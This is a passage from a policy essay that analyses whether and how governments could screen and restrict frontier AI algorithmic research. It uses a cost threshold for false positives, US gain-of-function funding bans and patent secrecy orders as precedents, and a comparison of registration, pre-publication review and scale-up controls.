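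All these inputs are illustrative, and the success rates from re-tests cannot simply replace them. Zhao and colleagues' re-test alone gives rates from 5% to 32%, depending on the criterion. The methods they tested had already worked in their inventors' experiments, while a regulator would also see proposals that nobody had tried. Success in the re-test also meant beating a baseline in a small model, which is far short of a material advance toward superintelligence. But a method can fail a re-test and later prove useful, and under the broader wording of the ban, even small improvements would count. Regulation would also change which proposals the regulator sees, since researchers who expect a ban might drop their most promising projects or describe them as something else.

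An accuracy of 80% is probably too high. The best forecasting system picked the better of two published ideas 77% of the time. If each pair had contained one advance and one harmless project, the same bell curves would imply about 70% accuracy on single projects.

### Weighing the two errors

Let K be the cost of blocking a harmless project and L the harm of letting an advance through, after subtracting its benefits. If a project has probability p of being an advance, restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)K, and allowing it has an expected cost of pL. Restriction is better when pL is larger than (1 − p)K, which means

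p > K / (K + L)

If a missed advance does five times as much harm as a false positive (L = 5K), the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

In the first example above, a flagged project has a 17.4% chance of being an advance, and a project that the reviewer clears still has a 1.3% chance. At L = 5K, the regulator should restrict the flagged projects, though only just, and allow the others. At L = 100K, even the cleared projects exceed the threshold, so the regulator should restrict everything and has no use for the reviewer. The total costs, in multiples of K, are as follows:

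| Harm of one missed advance | Restrict nothing | Restrict flagged projects | Restrict everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 950 |
| 5 | 250 | 240 | 950 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 390 | 950 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,190 | 950 |

With these numbers, reviewing projects is worthwhile only if L is between about 5 and 76 times K. The range is about 2 to 36 times K if 10% of projects are advances, and about 25 to 396 times K if 1% are.

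In the formula, doubling the odds that a project is an advance has the same effect as doubling the ratio of L to K. But people disagree much more about that ratio than about base rates. Base rates of 1% and 10% differ by a factor of ten. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, which makes L enormous for any research that contributes to that risk. Someone who expects better algorithms to bring mainly cheaper and more useful software would put L below K, or even below zero, and restrict nothing. More re-tests and better forecasts could narrow the disagreement about base rates, but they would hardly affect the one about L and K.

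US law already restricts information by default in one field. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data about the manufacture of nuclear weapons secret unless a government commission decided that publication was safe. Under this "born secret" rule, nobody has to predict which facts will prove dangerous. The rule would be harder to apply to machine learning, because the same training method can serve a chatbot, a translation program and a medical model.

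The decision rule also assumes that restriction works. If restriction prevents an advance only with probability q, because other people may make the same discovery anyway, the threshold becomes K/(K + qL). With L = 100K and q = 10%, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Enforcement would become harder if AI systems did most of the research, because such systems are easy to copy and easier to hide than human experts.

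### What a leaky screen could achieve

A reviewer who misses a fifth of advances will almost certainly let some through, but the restriction could still slow progress. Scher and colleagues want research limits mainly to protect their proposed agreement's limits on compute. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Private owners could keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and takes about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, or two years to reach 10²⁴.

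If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after 4.2 years a run of 10²² FLOP will match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Anyone with 16 chips could then train a model at the level where the ban now begins, in a week and without approval. If screening stopped four-fifths of this progress, measured on a log scale, efficiency would grow by a factor of 3^0.2, or about 1.25, per year, and the same hundredfold gain would take 21 years.

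Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times per year for recent algorithmic progress. At 60 times, the change would take 5.6 years with the screen instead of 1.1. Either delay could help someone who wants time for safety research, even though the reviewer would have missed many advances.

This calculation assumes that progress consists of many advances of similar size. If a few large ones produce most of it, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a single mistake could undo years of restriction. Scher and colleagues worry especially about sudden jumps because these might come with little warning. Reviewers would also have very few past examples to teach them how to recognize such a jump beforehand.

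### Arguments for stopping research early

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it by arguing that AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so progress would continue if governments limited only one. They also want to guard against new approaches to AI that need much less computing power than today's.

Another argument is that a regulator can release a withheld paper later but cannot undo a publication. In a table of ways governments could lose control, Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. If a temporary hold does a tenth as much harm as a permanent ban, and the regulator learns whether the paper is dangerous before the hold ends, then at L = 5K the threshold is about 2% for a hold, compared with 17% for a ban.

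However, the regulator will learn the truth only if someone gathers evidence, and a hold prevents the experiments that would be most informative. The controlled class in Article VIII would avoid this problem by letting researchers test an idea while governments watched. Holds also have to end, but they can last much longer than planned.

Supporters of restriction can also argue from the high failure rates that false positives do little harm, because most flagged ideas would have achieved little anyway. But a project that does not advance frontier AI can still be useful. A ban on architecture search in 2017, for example, would have prevented Google from developing its faster image networks for phones. The exemption for specific applications would protect some of this work, but not general methods that turn out to be useful mainly in ordinary products.

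Ideas that fail at first can also prove useful later, as linear attention did. A regulator who had approved it because of its weak results in 2023 could not have taken it out of circulation later, which favours caution. But the same history weakens the claim that blocking failed ideas loses little, because some of them will turn out to be valuable. It also means that a regulator needs a procedure for revising its decisions.

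### What happened when the United States restricted pathogen research

The US government has already restricted biological research based on its expected results, so critics can point to actual consequences. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. The disputed kind makes pathogens more harmful or helps them spread more easily. This can help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks, but it could also cause an outbreak if a pathogen escaped.

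GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes the US government's strictest review, which is for research that might create or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. The government rarely used it. From 2018 to July 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, referred four projects for this review. Three became acceptable after changes, and the fourth received no funding. Over roughly the same period, the NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on agents covered by a related policy on research that others could misuse. The two policies cover different research, so these numbers do not give a referral rate. The health agencies do not publish enough about their decisions for outsiders to estimate how often reviewers were wrong.

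In May 2025, an executive order required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces the NIH's account of what followed. Staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed the ones they judged did not. The NIH's leadership called this judgement inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list for a "temporary pause".

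The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. The NIH had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research faulted the list for including work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

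The share of dangerous projects probably changed little between the four referrals and the 40 suspensions, but the definition and the treatment of doubtful cases both changed. The staff had asked whether a project was dangerous, while the leadership wanted every project that could be dangerous. The text of Article VIII, which uses the word "materially", differs in the same way from the commentary, which uses "might".

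### Defenders and critics of the 2026 ban

In July 2026 the government replaced the suspension order with a permanent policy that bans federal funding for seven kinds of gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the government's justification that in some clear cases the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks and nobody should do the research anywhere. GAO's findings give this view some support. GAO found broad agreement that such research poses safety and security risks, but no agreement on how far it had directly led to vaccines or treatments. Under the decision rule, defenders of the ban can argue that L is a pandemic and K is modest.

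Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the microbiologists' society ASM, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. Segal thought it riskier to prohibit research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. ASM warned that the policy's broad definitions of several categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks. In a letter about the earlier suspensions, it had also objected that the research already received close scrutiny.

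Other critics worried about research that the policy does not name. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease. Scientists told the outlet that they could not easily know in advance whether an experiment would break the rules. They can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years for a violation, so cautious researchers may also avoid neighbouring topics. The harm from false positives then includes the loss of projects that are never submitted for review.

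Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long called for tighter control of risky pathogen research, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules harder to understand. People can therefore think a danger is serious and still doubt that officials can define it well enough to ban it.

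The temporary pause has also lasted more than a year. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until agencies had set up a review body and written guidance, and Huxiu reported in September 2026 that the 40 projects were still waiting. A hold should cause a loss of only a tenth of K, but the loss is as large as a ban's if the hold lasts until the researchers have left or the funding has expired.

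Segal's alternative applies only partly to AI. Better laboratories can contain a virus, but a training method becomes more dangerous when people outside the laboratory learn about it, and Scher points out that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Gronvall's objection applies more directly. Penalties for banned AI research could include prison, and uncertainty about what is banned would affect people doing permitted research as well as those doing banned research.

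Scher lists 28 ways to verify compliance with AI restrictions, including interviews with researchers, monitoring software on their work devices, and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could apply them badly. But Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This argument depends on expecting superintelligence fairly soon, and someone who doesn't expect it would see little benefit to justify the surveillance.

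### Patent secrecy orders

Patents provide a longer record of restriction before publication. Under the US rule, if the head of an interested government agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold both the application and the patent for as long as national security requires (Federal Register, 2025).

The Federation of American Scientists (2018), a research group that obtains the figures from the patent office, counted 5,792 orders in effect in September 2018. Its later figures show a sharp rise in new orders:

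| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

Squires (2026), testifying for the patent office, reported about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, up 2% from the year before. The fiscal 2024 total was therefore about 466,000, with one new secrecy order for every 1,300 applications. By comparison, the hypothetical reviewer flagged almost one in four AI projects.

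The rate can be low partly because the agencies seem to look mainly for inventions with military uses, which they can often recognise from the application. The Army, Navy and Air Force requested 293 of the 356 new orders in 2024. None of that year's orders applied to private inventors, according to the Federation of American Scientists, although 25 did the year before. Most of this record therefore provides little evidence about how a government would control university researchers and AI companies.

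The orders also tend to stay in force. Over the five years in the table, agencies imposed 674 and lifted 81. Nobody outside the government can tell how many of the remaining orders are mistakes, because the agencies do not publish their criteria. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether anyone had patented an invention released in 2018, the patent office had no record of it. The inventions may have lost their value during the years of secrecy, or they may never have had much.

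The legal basis for restricting private research is also uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists calls secrecy orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect, because they stop people from speaking before they have done anything wrong. Scher and colleagues mention a 1979 case in which the US government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the "born secret" rule.

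Such restrictions can do harm when a technology has wide civilian uses, as they did with encryption. US agencies placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to encryption, and until 1996 export rules treated it as a military good, which held back its use by private companies. Encryption now protects everyday payments and messages. Officials were right that it mattered to national security, but they could not have determined from its importance alone whether restricting it was worthwhile.

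### Checking plans, papers or large training runs

A regulator could check research when someone proposes it, when the results are ready for publication, or when a developer wants to use it in a large model. A regulator who checks later has better evidence, but the idea has had more time to spread.

| Checkpoint | Evidence available | What the regulator can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
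| Registration of plans | A written proposal | The experiment | Poor predictions |
| Review before publication | Results, usually from small models | The spread of the method | Developers can use a method without publishing it |
| Control at scale-up | The code for a large training run | Use of the method on monitored chips | Secret clusters and methods that need little compute |

Registration would happen before anyone had discovered anything dangerous, but reviewers would have only a description of the research to judge. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict, and says registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. Skipping registration would plainly break the rules, while a researcher with an approved plan would have followed them. This benefit does not depend on accurate forecasts. AI tools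 could speed up the process, though they would make many of the same errors as other forecasters.

Review before publication can take the results of small experiments into account. It also fits the argument that publication is irreversible. But by then the researchers, and perhaps their colleagues, already know the result. A company that keeps its methods secret could continue to use them, so this check would affect universities more than the developers of the leading closed models. The draft agreement also calls for governments to set up secure ways to report and contain inadvertent discoveries, which implies that some restricted results will come from permitted projects.

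Restricting methods at scale-up avoids much of the problem of predicting which research will matter. Inspectors would check whether training code run on monitored chips used new methods relevant to frontier AI. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement would allow only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. With a whitelist, inspectors could check whether a method was listed without having to predict how much it would improve a model. Harmless ideas could still go through small trials, so a false positive would do less harm than it would under a ban on the research itself.

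Because many ideas fail in larger models, a group with a small secret cluster would also want to test its ideas on large monitored clusters. Scher considers reviewing training code especially valuable for this reason, although it cannot prevent someone from both developing and using a method on hidden chips.

Controls that apply only when a method is scaled up would not stop most discoveries. By Barnett's count, the experiments that introduced the transformer used 1/250 of the compute at which monitoring would begin. About half of the innovations in Barnett's inventory needed fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. If researchers could publish freely below the threshold, algorithms would keep getting more efficient until the threshold no longer prevented much. Controls on scale-up can therefore replace restrictions on research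 for a while, but how long depends on the speed of algorithmic progress.

Halting AI chip production would not require judging individual research ideas. Barnett and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades even without research restrictions. Scher argued a year later that an agreement that lets chip production continue would need controls on both chips and research. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would be about 59,000 times as high after a decade. A chip moratorium alone could therefore delay dangerous AI by decades only if the shortage of compute also slowed the search for better algorithms.
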